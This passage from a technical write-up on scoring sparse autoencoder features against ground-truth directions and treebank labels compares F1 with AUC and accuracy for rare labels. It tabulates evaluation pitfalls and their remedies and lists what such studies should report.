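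The best SAEs, which used the Matryoshka design, reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while supervised logistic regression on the same activations reached 0.974. Every true feature is a single direction by construction, so the remaining errors cannot come from categories missing from the activations. This supports the earlier point that low agreement does not prove that a model lacks a category.

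The supervised probes also illustrate why the choice of measure matters for rare labels:

| Measure | Average for supervised probes |
|---|---|
| AUC | 0.9999 |
| Accuracy | 0.9998 |
| Precision | 0.980 |
| Recall | 0.968 |
| F1 | 0.974 |

These averages cover the 4,096 most frequent directions. Even a detector that never fired would be right more than 99 per cent of the time on them, so accuracy can hardly distinguish a good detector from a useless one. The result looks perfect when measured by AUC, but precision is about 98 per cent, which means about one firing in fifty is wrong.

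The average F1 of 0.88 is taken over SAE features, not true directions. The SAEs have 4,096 features, so at least three quarters of the directions are not matched to any feature, and these do not lower the score. If each feature matched a different direction and unmatched directions scored zero, the average over directions would be 0.22. The same choice arises in a treebank study, where averaging over features measures how good the typical feature is and averaging over labels measures how much of the tagset the dictionary covers.

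An SAE can do better on other measures of quality but worse on F1. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which select their active features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but had poor F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the strength of the true features more variable, the SAEs' directions matched the true ones better, but F1 fell because weak activations became hard to distinguish from interference. An SAE could therefore learn a good direction for nouns but miss many nouns that activate it only weakly.

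As the number of active features rose from 15 to 45 per sample, recall increased and precision decreased. Someone comparing two SAEs on a treebank could mistake this for a difference in how broad their grammatical features are.

The benchmark is a best case, since real models may not store every property as a single direction. It is meant as a minimum test that an SAE should pass before anyone expects it to work on a language model.

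### Choosing and reporting a score

The table gives the likely direction of error for each choice, including several from earlier sections.

| Choice | Effect on apparent agreement | Reason | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced test set | Too high, especially for broad features | Few other words remain to produce false positives | Recompute precision for ordinary text |
| AUC or accuracy on a rare label | Too high | True negatives outnumber everything else | Report precision, recall and F1 |
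| Precision alone | Too high for narrow features | Misses do not count | Add recall |
| Recall alone | Too high for broad features | False positives do not count | Add precision |
| Any feature in a group may fire | Recall too high | Every added feature can only raise coverage | Compare with random groups that fire as often |
| One average over all labels | Hides failures on some labels | Common or easy labels compensate | Give a score for each label |
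| Many-to-one matching | Too high for large dictionaries | Narrow features match one tag easily | Limit the number of features per label |
| One-to-one matching | Too low for divided labels | Useful subtypes count as errors | Score finer labels and small groups too |
| Selecting and scoring on the same words | Too high | The search favours lucky features | Use separate documents |
| No word-identity baseline | Too high | Most words nearly always have one tag | Score ambiguous words separately |
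| Firing threshold | Either way | Weak activations may follow another category | Choose it on the selection text |
| Subword rule | Either way | A feature may fire on only one piece of a word | Report single-token words separately |

A study that scores features against a treebank should report at least:

- the treebank version, the split, and the number of words with each label in the scored text;
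- the true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives for each label and its chosen feature or group, from which a reader can compute every firing-based measure above;
- the number of candidate features, the selection rule, and the documents used for selection;
- the firing threshold, the subword rule, and the treatment of first tokens;
- the same scores for a word-identity baseline and for features from a random dictionary.
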